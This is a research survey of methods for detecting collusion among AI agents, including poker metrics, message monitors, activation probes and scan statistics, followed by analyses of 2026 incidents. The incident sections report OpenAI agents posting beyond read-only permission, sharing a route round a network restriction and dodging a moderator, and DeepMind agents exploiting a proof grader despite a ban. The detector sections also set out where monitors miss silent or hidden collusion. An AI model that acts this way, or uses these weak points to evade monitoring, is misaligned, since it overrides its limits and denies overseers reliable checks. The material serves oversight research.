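Mazrooei, Archibald and Bowling (2013), in *Automating Collusion Detection in Sequential Games*, built a detector for poker that needs no description of what collusion looks like. It estimates how much each player's actions helped or hurt everyone at the table. Before and after every action, a formula predicts what each player would win if everyone finished the hand using a standard strategy. If A raises and B's predicted winnings go up by 8, A's action was worth 8 to B. Adding up these changes over a hand gives a collusion table, such as this one for three players.

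| Effect on | A's actions | B's actions | C's actions | Luck of the cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | +13 | +1 | −20 |
| B | +8 | −6 | +2 | −25 |
| C | −5 | −7 | −3 | +45 |

(The paper prints +2 for C's effect on A, but its own totals and scores require +1.)

Each player's column adds up to zero, since one player's gain is a loss to the others. A and B both lost money on this hand because of bad cards, yet they helped each other a lot. The pair's total impact is the sum of their effects on themselves and on each other, −3 + 13 + 8 − 6 = 12. The total is −10 for A and C, and −14 for B and C. A related score, marginal impact, subtracts each player's effect on the third player from its effect on the suspected partner, then adds the two results. For A and B this is (8 + 5) + (13 + 7) = 33.

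Mazrooei and colleagues tested the scores on 14 computer players, seven strong and seven weak. The players included two colluding pairs, one strong and one weak, whose members valued each other's winnings at 90% of their own. Four other players were "accidental colluders" that always played as if they were colluding with whoever sat on their left or right. Every possible trio played a million hands.

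Total impact ranked the two colluding pairs first and second out of 91. The weak pair would have been hard to find from their winnings, because both players lost money overall. With a different formula for predicting winnings, the weak pair dropped to fourth, behind two pairs of accidental colluders. Marginal impact ranked a pair of accidental colluders first. Mazrooei and colleagues therefore recommend using the method to decide whom to investigate, and do not treat a high score as proof of collusion.

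The colluding pairs stayed in the top four when each trio played only 100,000 hands. Any two players share 12 trios, so each pair still played 1.2 million hands together. Professional online players often play more than 400,000 hands a year. At that rate, two of them would take three years to play that many hands together, even if they always sat at the same table.

A detector can also check whether two players' actions are related. Bonjour, Aggarwal and Bhargava (2022), in *Information theoretic approach to detect collusion in multi-agent games*, measured the mutual information between players' actions, which is how much one player's choice reveals about another's. Suppose two players each choose rock, paper or scissors equally often. If they choose independently, the mutual information is zero. If the second copies the first in half the rounds and chooses at random in the rest, it is about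 0.33 bits, and if the second always copies, it is 1.58 bits. Bonjour and colleagues found the measure a good indication of collusion in repeated rock-paper-scissors, and extended it to poker. AI agents can have high mutual information without colluding, because two copies of a model that see the same history may choose alike.

*Colosseum* studies agents that are supposed to cooperate, for example by dividing up software tasks or moving patients between hospitals. The simulations score every possible division of the work, so an auditor knows what the best joint result would have been. The auditor also calculates each agent's regret, here the reward it missed by not changing its own choice. A coalition has done well at the others' expense if its members have less regret than outsiders:

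coalition advantage = outsiders' average regret − members' average regret

In the main experiment, two agents with ordinary instructions received a private channel. The coalition advantage rose in 11 of the 19 models tested, while an AI judge that read the messages raised its collusion score by a point or more in only two of them. *Colosseum* presents these results as evidence of hidden collusion that nobody asked for, but the count of 11 is weak support. If the channel made no difference and the advantage were equally likely to rise or fall in each model, it would rise in 11 or more models 32% of the time. The channel also let the two agents communicate more, and the experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of secrecy. The results are clearer for coalitions whose prompts told them to maximise their own joint reward. Their advantage rose in 15 of 19 models, and a rise in 15 or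 more would happen by chance only about 1% of the time.

Some agents used their messages to plan collusion but then acted normally, which *Colosseum* calls "collusion on paper". They may have coordinated badly, or had no useful way to collude. In the hospital simulation, members of covert coalitions that controlled shared resources came close to their best possible results, with regrets of 0.02 to 0.08, compared with 0.20 to 0.32 for covert coalitions made up only of departments.

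Across models, the judge's score and the coalition advantage were almost unrelated, with correlations of −0.24 without the collusive prompt and −0.14 with it. An auditor who read only the messages would therefore accuse some agents that did no harm and miss others that did. Checking the group's total result would not be enough either, because covert coalitions left it close to the honest baseline. The auditor has to compare individual agents. *Colosseum* assumes that the auditor already knows who is in the coalition, which makes this comparison easier than it would be in practice.

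### Detectors that read messages

Agents that belong to different companies pose a harder problem, because no auditor can inspect all the models. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a detector for this case that uses only the agents' behaviour. It combines word statistics, message timing, patterns of tool use and the mutual information between what agents write and what happens afterwards. It also shuffles the agents' identities many times and checks whether the link between agents and outcomes is stronger with the real identities than with the shuffled ones.

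To set the threshold, the operator runs the detector on episodes known to be honest and picks a score that only 1% of them exceed. This takes at least 99 honest episodes, and a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 takes at least 999. Ghanem has not yet measured how well the detector works, and the result tables in the paper contain placeholders.

The paper does prove a limit on what any detector of this kind can achieve:

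recall ≤ false-alarm rate + √(ε/2)

Here ε is the relative entropy between honest and collusive behaviour, a standard measure of how different two distributions are. If ε is 0.005 and the false-alarm rate is 1%, no test can catch more than 6% of colluding groups. If the auditor sees only a quarter of the messages, and the messages are independent, the limit drops to 3.5%.

However, the limit applies to a fixed amount of evidence. Relative entropy adds up over independent episodes, so 100 similar episodes raise it to 0.5 and the limit on recall to 51%. An auditor who can link the episodes can therefore, in principle, eventually catch colluders who keep using the same slightly unusual code. Ghanem points out that detectors that start afresh in each session will miss a message spread over several sessions.

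Tailor's *Audit the Whisper* (2025) collects evidence over repeated runs. According to Mohsin and Rahman, it combines several text-based tests into one sequential test for groups with fixed membership. Ghanem adds that the method adapts only to codes from a fixed family, and that Tailor tested it on agents without tools.

Rose and colleagues explain a general way to combine runs, though they have not tested it on agents. Each run gives a p-value, and the tester converts it into a bet against honesty. One of the simplest conversions is

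e = 1 / (2√p)

A p-value of 0.01 gives a factor of 5, and a p-value of 0.5 gives about 0.7. The tester multiplies the factors from successive runs and raises an alarm when the product reaches 100, the usual threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate. Three independent runs with p-values of 0.01 are enough to raise the alarm, since 5 × 5 × 5 = 125. This works only with valid p-values, so the tester can't use a detector's raw suspicion score instead.

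The evidence on detecting collusion by reading the messages from a single discussion is discouraging. Mohsin and Rahman tested two AI judges and two trained text classifiers on committees that had not yet voted. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the detectors caught 10% to 25% of attempts to collude. In NARCBench, a benchmark by Rose and colleagues, two blackjack players pass signals through table talk. A Claude Sonnet monitor that had seen a few examples of collusion detected it in 11 of 20 such games.

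Messages are more useful for detecting collusion when agents collude openly. Mohsin and Rahman also tried detectors on the peer-review game of Shi and colleagues, in which agents accept work they can't check. A classifier that only counted words reached an AUROC of 0.89, because the agents discussed in chat what they were doing. An activation probe scored 0.50. Rose and colleagues had found almost no stated coordination in that game, but they used their own runs and looked at the agents' justifications and reflections.

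### Detectors that read internal states

Rose and colleagues propose HELIOS, a framework that gives every agent its own activation probe. To train the probe, they record activations from the model's middle layers at the end of each agent's message. Logistic regression then finds the direction in these activations that best separates colluders from honest agents. A new agent's score is how far its activations point in that direction.

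The next step is to combine the agents' scores without knowing which of them are colluding, or how many. HELIOS treats this as a comparison between one honest hypothesis and many collusive ones. For every possible group G, it asks how much more likely the scores would be if G were colluding, and takes the highest ratio:

Λ = max over G of p(scores | G colludes) / p(scores | nobody colludes)

With four agents there are 11 possible groups of two or more, and with 20 there are over a million. The test can instead average the ratios over all groups. Neither version is always better, because the best test depends on how many agents collude and how strongly each one's score changes. If only one agent has an unusual score, looking at the highest score works well. If several have slightly raised scores, adding them up works better.

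Rose and colleagues use five simpler statistics in their experiments. Peak Suspicion is the highest score in the group. Deception Split is the average of the two highest scores minus the average of the two lowest, on the assumption that two of the four agents are colluding. The other three combine several features of the scores or compare the agents' full internal states.

Rose and colleagues trained the probes on 50 committee scenarios from 17 fields, such as medicine, hiring and finance. Two of four agents received secret instructions to push the committee towards a particular option. They kept only the 36 runs in which both colluders coordinated and voted as planned. On scenarios from fields left out of training, at least three of the five statistics reached an AUROC of 1.00 in every model.

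They then used the same probes on six new kinds of task, including stock recommendations and news reports. The best statistic's AUROC fell to between 0.72 and 0.93, depending on the model. In the one model for which they report this figure, the best method caught only 38% of colluding groups at a 1% false-alarm rate. The false-alarm rate is itself uncertain because there were only 36 honest runs. With so few runs, a 1% limit allows no false alarms, as Mohsin and Rahman point out. Zero false alarms in 36 runs is consistent with a true rate of up to about 8%.

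One of these tasks closely resembles monitoring. A programmer submits code with a deliberate security flaw, and a colluding reviewer comments only on things like naming and style. The best statistic reached 0.93 or higher in three models and 0.80 in the fourth. But each model had at most six colluding and six honest runs of this task, so each score is based on at most 36 pairings of a colluding run with an honest one.

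Collusion was harder to detect when nobody had instructed the agents to collude. In the peer-review game, three of the five statistics did no better than guessing, and the best reached an AUROC of 0.73. Deception Split, the most successful method at the strict threshold, had an AUROC of 0.51.

### Finding a group of unknown size

Deception Split works poorly if the number of colluders is not two. Mohsin and Rahman replaced it with a scan statistic, a method originally designed to find clusters of cases on a map. It looks for the group of agents whose scores stand out most from everyone else's:

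S(C) = (average score in C − average score outside C) / √(1/|C| + 1/(n − |C|))

C is a possible group of colluders, |C| is its size, and n is the number of agents. The square root adjusts for group size because averages of small groups vary more.

Suppose five agents have scores of 2.6, 2.2, 0.3, −0.1 and −0.5, on a scale where honest agents' scores average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. There are 30 possible groups of one to four agents, but the best candidate group of each size is the one with the highest-scoring agents, so only four groups need checking.

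| Suspected group | Average inside | Average outside | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring agent | 2.60 | 0.48 | 1.90 |
| Top two | 2.40 | −0.10 | 2.74 |
| Top three | 1.70 | −0.30 | 2.19 |
| Top four | 1.25 | −0.50 | 1.57 |

The top two agents are therefore the suspects. If the auditor had named them beforehand, a score of 2.74 or more would arise by chance only about 0.3% of the time. But the scan selected the highest-scoring of 30 groups, and the chance that at least one honest group reaches 2.74 may be as high as 9%, which would not justify an alarm at a 1% false-alarm rate. If both suspects had scored one point higher, S would be 3.83 and the chance of at least one honest group reaching it would be at most 0.2%. Mohsin and Rahman account for this selection by running the same scan on honest episodes and using the results to set the threshold.

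On Mohsin and Rahman's committees, the scan identified the colluding group exactly in nearly all cases, without being given its size. To raise an alarm during the discussion, they used a simpler rule based only on the highest agent score in the latest round. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught 93% of attempts, usually in the same round that the colluders received their instructions. Agents that have only just heard of a plan have had little chance to act on it, so the probe may be responding to the instruction rather than to collusion.

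### Agents that refuse to collude

In NARCBench, every colluder had received an instruction to collude and no honest agent had. A probe could therefore score perfectly by recognising the instruction, without detecting anything about what the agent had decided to do. Mohsin and Rahman built a benchmark of 2,500 committee episodes and 1,476 code-review episodes to separate the effect of the instruction from that of the agent's decision.

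Each committee has three to eight agents, which discuss a case for four rounds and then vote between two options. The evidence supports one option, and any colluders want the other. The colluders receive a secret brief with a motive and instructions to steer the group without being noticed. If there are at least two of them, they also get a private channel. The code-review episodes work the same way, but the colluders want the board to approve code with a hidden flaw.

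The important addition is agents that receive the same brief and invitation to coordinate as the colluders, plus a note that they have decided not to take part. These agents nearly always declined the invitation in private. Other honest agents either coordinate in private for a good reason or openly say that they prefer the colluders' option.

The probe method from NARCBench couldn't distinguish agents that colluded from agents that were asked to collude but refused, with an AUROC of 0.46. Mohsin and Rahman also rebuilt AcMAS, a published detector that flags agents whose internal states differ from normal. It flagged 88% of colluders, 85% of refusers and 76% of agents that were coordinating honestly, but only 19% of agents without any special instructions. An operator using either detector would accuse agents of colluding when they had only been asked to.

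A new probe, trained with refusers among the honest examples, separated colluders from refusers with an AUROC of 1.00 and caught 86% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate. But the refusers' prompts differed from the colluders' by the note about refusing, so the probe might have learned to detect the note. To check this, Mohsin and Rahman deleted the brief, the note and the private messages, and fed the agents' public messages through the model again, which lowered the AUROC to 0.61.

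The drop was smaller in other settings (to 0.75 on code review, and to 0.77 and 0.80 with two larger models), so the probe detects something besides the instruction. Deleting the brief also gives the probe unfamiliar input, which could explain some of the drop.

A comparison without any deletion supports the same conclusion. Some agents that received the collusion brief without the note about refusing never acted on it. They made no private deal and did not vote for the colluders' option. The probe still flagged 59% of these runs, compared with 90% of the runs in which the colluders acted on the brief.

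A detector may also be able to recognise colluders without looking inside the model. A simple classifier using only message length, speaking position, number of messages and group size separated colluders from ordinary honest agents with an AUROC of 0.88. Its AUROC for separating colluders from agents that refused to collude was 0.54, close to chance. High scores in tests without refusers are therefore poor evidence that a detector has found collusion.

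The refusers are an imperfect control group because the note determined their decision. In 24% of the refusal runs, an automatic check also found signs that agents sided with the colluders' option, mostly in private. If some refusers were really colluding, the probe's true performance would be somewhat better than measured, but this can't explain why it did so much worse once the brief was removed.

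### Votes and silent colluders

The timing of a test can also make a detector look better than it is. Researchers often count an attempt as successful collusion only if every colluder votes for the chosen option, so a detector run after the vote can find these cases from the votes alone. Mohsin and Rahman tried a rule that flags any committee in which someone voted for the colluders' option. It reached an AUROC of 0.990 without reading any of the arguments, but caught nothing when run before the vote.

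The AI judges that read the discussion had the same advantage, with an AUROC of 0.97 after the vote and 0.67 before it. In code review, honest boards sometimes approve bad code too, so the voting rule caught only 15% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate, although its AUROC was still 0.98.

Results are legitimate evidence, and Duggan and Levitt's sumo analysis used only results. But here the researchers partly define collusion by the votes, whereas Duggan and Levitt did not define a fixed bout as one that the wrestler on the margin won. The rule also relies on knowing which option the colluders want. A real auditor would usually have neither advantage. Testing before the vote and including failed attempts gives a fairer picture of what a detector adds.

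The comparison between probes and text monitors can also mislead. In 57% of the committee attempts, no colluder argued publicly for the chosen option before the vote, so even a perfect reader would have had little evidence. To estimate how much the public discussion could reveal, Mohsin and Rahman had a model label which option each message supported. Its labels matched the majority view of three people on 97% of a sample of 60 messages. The researchers then trained a classifier on every agent's position in every round.

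This classifier caught 5% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate, compared with 86% for the probe. Among the attempts without public arguments, it caught none and the probe caught 77%. The probe's lead is real, but most of it probably comes from the secret brief, which the text monitors never saw. (An operator who could read the brief would not need a probe to find it.)

Most silent attempts at collusion failed, and only 19% of successful attempts were silent. An operator who mainly wants to prevent bad decisions might therefore accept missing many silent attempts. In debate or monitoring, however, agents can collude simply by leaving a flaw unmentioned.

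### What the probes still detect

Mohsin and Rahman tested whether agents' internal states contain the decision to collude. They gave agents the collusion brief and told them that taking part was their own choice; 1,802 joined and 560 refused. Both groups had the same prompt, so a probe trained to separate them could not succeed by recognising the instruction.

This decision probe reached an AUROC of 0.98 on new scenarios, counting only agents that both agreed in private and voted as planned. On the original colluders and refusers, it scored 0.93 with the brief in place and 0.73 with the brief deleted, where the probe trained on instructed agents scored 0.61. So there is some trace of the decision in the model, though some of it may come from the wording of the agents' own messages, which remained in the input.

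The decision probe is much weaker as an alarm. The best version caught 45% of committee attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate. Its worst false alarms were for honest agents that had agreed on something in private, which suggests it partly detects agreement of any kind. Adding more examples of agents that joined didn't help.

The opposite test gives agents a collusive goal without instructing them to collude. Mohsin and Rahman trained one version of the model on colluders' replies, after removing the instructions to collude, and another on honest coordinators' replies. They then placed these versions on committees where every agent had the same honest prompt. Agents trained on colluders' replies voted for the wrong option 96% of the time, while those trained on honest coordinators' replies never did.

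The probe trained on instructed colluders separated the two versions with an AUROC of 0.995. It scored 0.991 on messages written before any of the suspect agents had argued publicly for the wrong option. The decision probe scored 0.928 overall. These results are good evidence that the probes don't respond only to words in a prompt. That matters because a real agent could pick up a bad goal in training, without any prompt mentioning it.

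There are two reasons for caution. First, the probe might be detecting a style learned from training on colluders' replies rather than a goal. Second, the old thresholds no longer worked. At the threshold meant to give 1% false alarms, the instruction probe flagged every run with a trained-in goal, but also 21% of runs with the honestly trained version and 28% of runs with the original model. The decision probe raised no false alarms but caught only 14% of runs with a trained-in goal.

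Mohsin and Rahman also tested whether the model uses the direction the probe reads. When they erased it from colluders' internal states, the success rate of collusion fell from 41% to 26%, while erasing a random direction had no such effect. Adding the probe's direction to refusers' internal states did not make them collude. They think the direction represents having a collusive goal and not rejecting it, which would fit most of their results. An operator might reasonably want an alarm for that, but the alarm would not prove that the agent has done anything.

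### Choosing between the detectors

The table compares the three kinds of detector. The catch rates for messages and internal states were measured on Mohsin and Rahman's committees before the vote, at a 1% false-alarm rate.

| | Results | Messages | Internal states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Actions, what they were worth to each agent, and a model of honest play | What the agents write to each other | The internal numbers of every agent |
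| Accuracy | In poker, both colluding pairs ranked in the top four of 91, alongside two innocent pairs | 10–25% of attempts caught | 86% caught by the instruction probe, 45% by the decision probe |
| Data for one verdict | About 1.2 million shared hands in poker | One discussion, or several runs for a sequential test | One discussion, after training on labelled episodes |
| What a flag can show | One agent's actions helped another | The agents discussed or signalled a plan | An agent probably has a collusive instruction or goal |
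| What it can't show | Whether they had a deal | Whether they carried out the plan | Whether the agent decided to act |

The accuracy figures are not directly comparable, because the poker players and the committees did different tasks. The figures also depend on a threshold suited to the task. When Mohsin and Rahman moved a probe from committees to code review, its false-alarm rate rose from 1% to 2.5%, and moving one from code review to committees raised the rate to 4.0%. Resetting the threshold using honest episodes of the new task corrects this and requires no examples of collusion. Even if the false-alarm rate really is 1%, most accusations will be false when collusion is rare.

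If a developer runs all the agents itself, a probe is a sensible first screen because it gives a score after a single discussion. The developer can then check whether the flagged agents' actions helped each other. When the agents come from several companies, an auditor will normally have only their results and messages. Agreement between methods is useful only if they don't share a weakness, so a judge and a probe that have both seen the vote don't provide independent evidence.

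### From committees to opponents

Most of these experiments use committees or teams that are meant to cooperate, where colluders with a shared goal deceive other agents in the group. In a fixed debate, by contrast, one side deliberately loses to the other, and there may be no other agents involved. The poker experiment involves opponents, but it needs a third player because the colluders' gains come from that player's losses.

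In a two-player zero-sum game, the total-impact score is always zero because it adds up the two players' columns, each of which sums to zero. Marginal impact doesn't work either, because it compares how a player treats its partner with how it treats a third player. A tester could instead compare the same debater across opponents, with a judge estimating each side's chance of winning after every statement. A debater whose own statements keep lowering its chances against one opponent, but not against others of similar strength, would deserve a closer look.

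Scan statistics have the same difficulty because they find colluders by comparing them with the other agents in the group. If both debaters collude, no honest agent is left for comparison. The tester would have to compare the debaters' scores with those from honest debates, which makes the choice of baseline much more important.

It is also unclear what a probe would detect in a debater that loses on purpose, because none of these experiments tested one. The existing probes were trained on agents that pushed for a wrong option while hiding their motive. An honest debater assigned the wrong side of a question may have to do something similar, so a probe could wrongly flag it as colluding. A debater that loses on purpose might just stop looking for objections, and its internal state could look like that of a lazy or weak debater.

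Another difference is that colluding committee members with a shared goal all gain from one decision, while colluding debaters may have to repay each other by trading wins across several debates. A probe that scores one episode at a time would not connect those wins.

Mohsin and Rahman's controls would carry over to an experiment with real opponents. Some debaters would accept an offer to fix the contest, and others would refuse the same offer. Weak debaters, and honest ones arguing for the wrong side, would serve as further comparisons. The detector would have to give its verdict before the judge announced a winner. Testing for collusion that nobody suggested would also require debaters that had learned during training to trade wins, and a way to identify them without using the detector.

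## What logs of real agent incidents show

Researchers who test a detector know which agents are colluding. After a real incident, nobody can be sure, and outside investigators usually have only part of the record. Two cases from 2026 give some idea of what they can still find out. OpenAI's agents shared answers on a public wiki for weeks, and agents began cheating in a Google DeepMind experiment meant to study collaboration.

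### Answers on a German wiki

In collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, four researchers working with the Nightingale Collective, an independent group, described about 18,000 posts by AI agents that identified themselves as OpenAI models. Most of the posts were on DSEwiki, a German-language wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. The researchers published their findings on 4 September 2026, two months after the agents stopped posting.

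The agents worked on timed research tasks, usually with five questions each. In one example, an agent had nearly 16 minutes for the first question, then a break of more than 43 minutes in which it could prepare for the next question without knowing what it would be. Later questions had very tight time limits, so answers from an agent that had already reached those questions were valuable. The agents found a way to post to the internet, although OpenAI had allowed them only to read it.

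OpenAI agents began posting lists of useful links on public wikis on 24 May, according to Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*. On 16 June they started writing to each other directly, and they made about 13,000 edits over the next week. They asked for answers and pooled results. On 20 June, one agent posted a way round a network restriction, and 14 minutes later another reported that it had worked. A volunteer moderator had meanwhile been deleting their pages by hand. When an agent noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, it made a backup page with a name that would come last.

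None of these agents was assigned to oppose or check another. OpenAI meant them to work separately, so what they did is more like copying in an exam than fixing a match. The Nightingale researchers call it collusion, meaning cooperation to gain an advantage the developers did not intend. The case is weak evidence of how often opposed agents would rig a contest, but researchers can use its large public record to try out detection methods.

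An examiner can look for signs of copying in the answers. With these agents, the signs might be correct answers that came faster than anyone could look them up, or odd mistakes that many agents shared. But outsiders don't have the agents' scores, and shared mistakes would be weak evidence if the agents were copies of one model.

### What OpenAI has said

At first, the researchers could only infer that the agents came from OpenAI. Nolan's *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026) reports that about half the accounts had names that referred to the company. ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* adds that about 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI often uses. This evidence was not conclusive, because anyone can choose such a name or rent such a server. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape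 their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI then confirmed the agents were its own, much as text messages confirmed the earlier suspicions in the sumo case.

Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* prints the company's statement in full. OpenAI considered the incident a case of misalignment, meaning the models did not follow their developers' intentions. It thought the incident was similar to cases it had already disclosed. It also said the AI community had no clear standard for reporting such cases. It did not say when it learned of this incident.

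The wiki's visitor records suggest that OpenAI knew about the agents' activity by 21 June, when internet addresses linked to the company first visited the site. The agents almost entirely stopped posting the next day. Given the timing, OpenAI probably stepped in, though the records alone don't prove it. Willison quotes a Reuters report in which people familiar with the matter said that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and that legal advisers were among those who resisted a wider investigation. An OpenAI spokesperson denied that its legal team had discouraged one.

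Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, argues that companies should not be free to decide whether to disclose such events. He points out that OpenAI's August report did not mention the wiki. That report covered the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, an AI platform, by OpenAI agents that were probably a separate group. On 16 September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which contains a voluntary reporting framework and six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour.

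Outsiders soon found more sites, including text-sharing pages where agents exchanged more than 100 messages about a task on cancer statistics in Iowa (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*). One German researcher gave the published data to his own AI agent and had it search for the odd names and stock phrases that the wiki agents used. His group of volunteers traced likely activity to at least 14 sites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Most of these finds consisted of only a handful of posts, and much of the evidence lacks independent confirmation. A search for known phrases will also miss any agents that wrote differently.

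The largest gap in the public record is the agents' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. An agent's post may show that it shared an answer, while its reasoning might show whether it knew it was breaking a rule. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) treats these traces as a way to identify the causes of an incident, and recommends what developers should keep for investigators. But the traces may become less informative. Nolan notes that OpenAI found the reasoning of its newer model, Astra, can reveal substantially less about potential misbehaviour.

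### A test that could not fail

The Nightingale researchers quoted the posts at length but did not measure how much the agents coordinated. Murtuza (2026) tried to measure this in *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* with a permutation test, which compares the real data with shuffled copies.

Suppose three agents each make two edits, and three pages each receive a pair of these edits on the same day. If every agent edits only its own page, no pair involves two different agents. If the six author names are assigned at random, with pages and times unchanged, only six of the 90 possible arrangements (about 7%) produce this pattern. This is mild evidence that agents tend to return to their own pages. If each pair instead involves two different agents, that is no evidence of coordination, because 48 of the 90 arrangements give the same result.

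With thousands of edits there are too many arrangements to list, so Murtuza used 2,000 random shuffles. The test counts pairs of edits to the same page within 24 hours and asks how many come from different agents. The p-value is

p = (1 + k) / (1 + 2,000)

where k is the number of shuffles with at least as many cross-agent pairs as the real data.

The first version's p-value of 0.0005 was not evidence of coordination, because the test would have given the same result for agents that ignored each other completely. The program had already used the real author names to discard every pair in which both edits came from the same agent, so all 2,286,667 remaining pairs were cross-agent pairs. Shuffling the names inevitably gave some pairs the same author twice, which could only lower the count. No shuffle could reach the real count, so k was zero and the p-value was 1/2,001, the lowest possible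 with 2,000 shuffles.

Murtuza noticed the error because the number of cross-agent pairs equaled the total number of pairs. A slightly less complete filter might have produced a similar p-value without this obvious clue.

The corrected test selects the pairs without regard to who wrote them. It is also two-sided, since agents might edit the same pages as each other more or less often than chance predicts. The table shows how the result depends on which agents and pages the analyst includes.

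| Agents included | General pages, such as the front page | Pairs | Pairs by different agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Excluded | 61,784 | 94.37% |
| At least 5 edits | Excluded | 27,162 | 88.55% |
| At least 10 edits | Excluded | 9,306 | 78.70% |
| At least 5 edits | Included | 556,513 | 95.17% |

In the main version (the second row), different agents made 24,052 of the 27,162 pairs, significantly fewer than in the shuffled data. The same agent tended to edit a page several times in a row, often to build up a long list of links.

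The last row shows how a few busy pages can dominate such a test. Adding eight general pages multiplied the number of pairs by 20, because it grows roughly with the square of the number of edits. The front page alone had 2,327 edits by 342 agents. Many agents would edit a front page whether or not they were working together, so Murtuza excluded the general pages from the test but kept them when searching the text for messages.

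The corrected result is poor evidence against coordination. The main version of the test includes 606 agents. If they had all been equally active, random shuffling would give different authors to more than 99.8% of the pairs, leaving only about 40 with the same author. The real data had 3,110 same-author pairs. Even if the agents had coordinated constantly and never edited the same page twice in a day, the number of cross-agent pairs could have exceeded chance by only about 40. Whenever an agent corrects its own post, it adds a same-author pair and lowers the cross-agent count. Murtuza also warns that the test has little power to detect moderate coordination among so many agents.

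A better shuffle would move each agent's whole editing session as a block, so that repeated edits by one agent were equally common in the real and shuffled data. Murtuza suggests another improvement, the quadratic assignment procedure. It relabels the agents throughout a table of who interacted with whom, which preserves more of the structure of their relationships.

### What the messages contained

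Unlike the edit counts, the text of the posts showed signs of agents passing information to each other. The program found language typical of this in 4,320 of the 13,692 edits that Murtuza analysed, or 31.6%. Many of these posts named the round that an agent had reached, gave the time left, asked urgently for a status report or directed others to a "relay" page. Murtuza notes that the Nightingale researchers also described at least one agent that sacrificed its own performance to help another that had fallen behind.

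The two results are consistent. An agent can read an answer and use it without editing the page, so a count of edits misses the exchange. One page of answers could help hundreds of agents while the log showed only one agent editing it repeatedly. Anyone who relied on the aggregate statistic would have missed coordination that was obvious from the text.

A keyword search can also miss messages between agents if it leaves out the words they use. Murtuza's first search used ordinary words for communication, such as "message", "send" and "reply", and found only 33 edits. The total stayed at 33 even after the search was expanded to more than 3,000 further edits, including those to the front page, where agents had written to each other a great deal. Murtuza then read samples of the posts and built a new list from the agents' own words. One of these, "relay", appeared in 2,868 posts.

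The figure of 4,320 is still an estimate. In a sample of 132 flagged edits, all contained at least one of the stronger terms, so stray symbols in web addresses probably didn't inflate the total much. But a post can contain "relay" or "timer" without passing on anything useful, and the check doesn't show how many messages the list missed. The list was also drawn from the posts it counts, so its success on this wiki doesn't show that it would work on another. It worked here because the agents wrote openly, and a word list would be much less useful against agents that hid their messages in ordinary text.

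The posts carry more than 3,700 names that the agents gave themselves. One agent could have used several names, and several agents could have used the same one. This is a problem for the permutation test and the count of distinct agents, which both assume that each name stands for one agent.

Other errors in the first analysis hid real behaviour. One program gave each edit only the first label that fitted, and because it checked a very common label early, it counted no cases of four rarer kinds of behaviour. Another program discarded agents with few edits before checking for restored pages, although many of the agents that restored deleted pages may have appeared only briefly. It also matched none of 5,217 deletions to a page, because the page names were written differently in two files. After the corrections, 3,969 deletions matched, and the analysis found 62 edits in which 53 named agents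 restored pages that the moderator had deleted.

Murtuza also found that pages received an average of 0.6 fewer edits in the week after a deletion than in the week before (p ≈ 10⁻¹⁰⁷). This is weaker evidence that deletions discouraged the agents than the p-value suggests. A page needs at least one edit before anyone can delete it, which biases the comparison toward more edits in the earlier week. Nearly all the agents also stopped on 22 June, probably because of OpenAI, which would have reduced later edits even if the deletions had no effect. Comparing deleted pages with similar pages that the moderator had not yet reached would be more informative.

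Murtuza does not claim that the numbers apply to other agents, since they come from a single incident. The analysis also does not measure several things that the Nightingale researchers described, including attempts to predict future questions and to impersonate the moderator.

### A swarm that began to cheat

Google DeepMind's case started as a study of how AI agents collaborate. Clark reports in *Import AI 472* that the researchers gave 100 agents, all running Gemini 3.1 Pro, 71 mathematics problems ranging from simple exercises to open conjectures. The agents could post on a public board, send private messages and study a shared library, to which the system added every proof that its automatic grader accepted. The researchers forbade cheating and told the agents that the grader would detect it.

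The agents started at 11:18, and by 12:15 they had solved 37 problems with valid proofs. One of them then found a flaw in the grader that let it pass without a real proof. The system published that agent's false proofs in the library like any others, and agents looking there for good methods found the exploit. Over the next 27 minutes, the swarm passed the remaining 34 problems with false proofs.

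Nine percent of the agents used the exploit without hesitation, 5% refused at first but later used it, and 24% objected in some way. The other 62% never noticed and kept working on honest proofs while the supply of problems ran out. Each problem went permanently to the first agent to solve it, so honest agents lost out as the cheating spread. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* quotes an agent that decided the warning "now appears to be a bluff" after seeing others cheat without consequence. The behaviour recurred in independent runs.

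As with the wiki, the agents had no duty to oppose each other. The researchers had told them to collaborate, and the offence was deceiving the grader. But several agents checked the others' work without being asked, which makes the case relevant to monitoring.

An auditor with only a list of solution times would have seen the pace roughly double, from one problem every 92 seconds to one every 48. If the swarm had worked at a constant pace, 34 or more of its 71 solutions would fall in the last 27 of the 84 minutes only about 0.4% of the time. That is suspicious, though an auditor who searched every possible interval for a jump would have to correct for the number of intervals searched. The speedup is more suspicious because agents would normally solve the easy problems first and then slow down, and this swarm solved every problem.

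A powerful and legitimate new proof technique could also explain the jump. The library was meant to let one agent's discovery help the rest, so the technique would have spread quickly and produced a burst of solutions. The auditor can't tell from the times alone whether the agents shared an insight or an exploit, and would have to examine the proofs or run them through a corrected grader. That may be enough to settle the matter in mathematics, but if one side deliberately loses a debate, there is no false proof to check.

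Results for individual agents would have helped more than the total, because a small group of cheaters took most of the late credit while the honest majority suddenly solved very little. But individual results still wouldn't have shown whether the successful agents had cheated or had just been the first to understand a new method.

### Agents as witnesses

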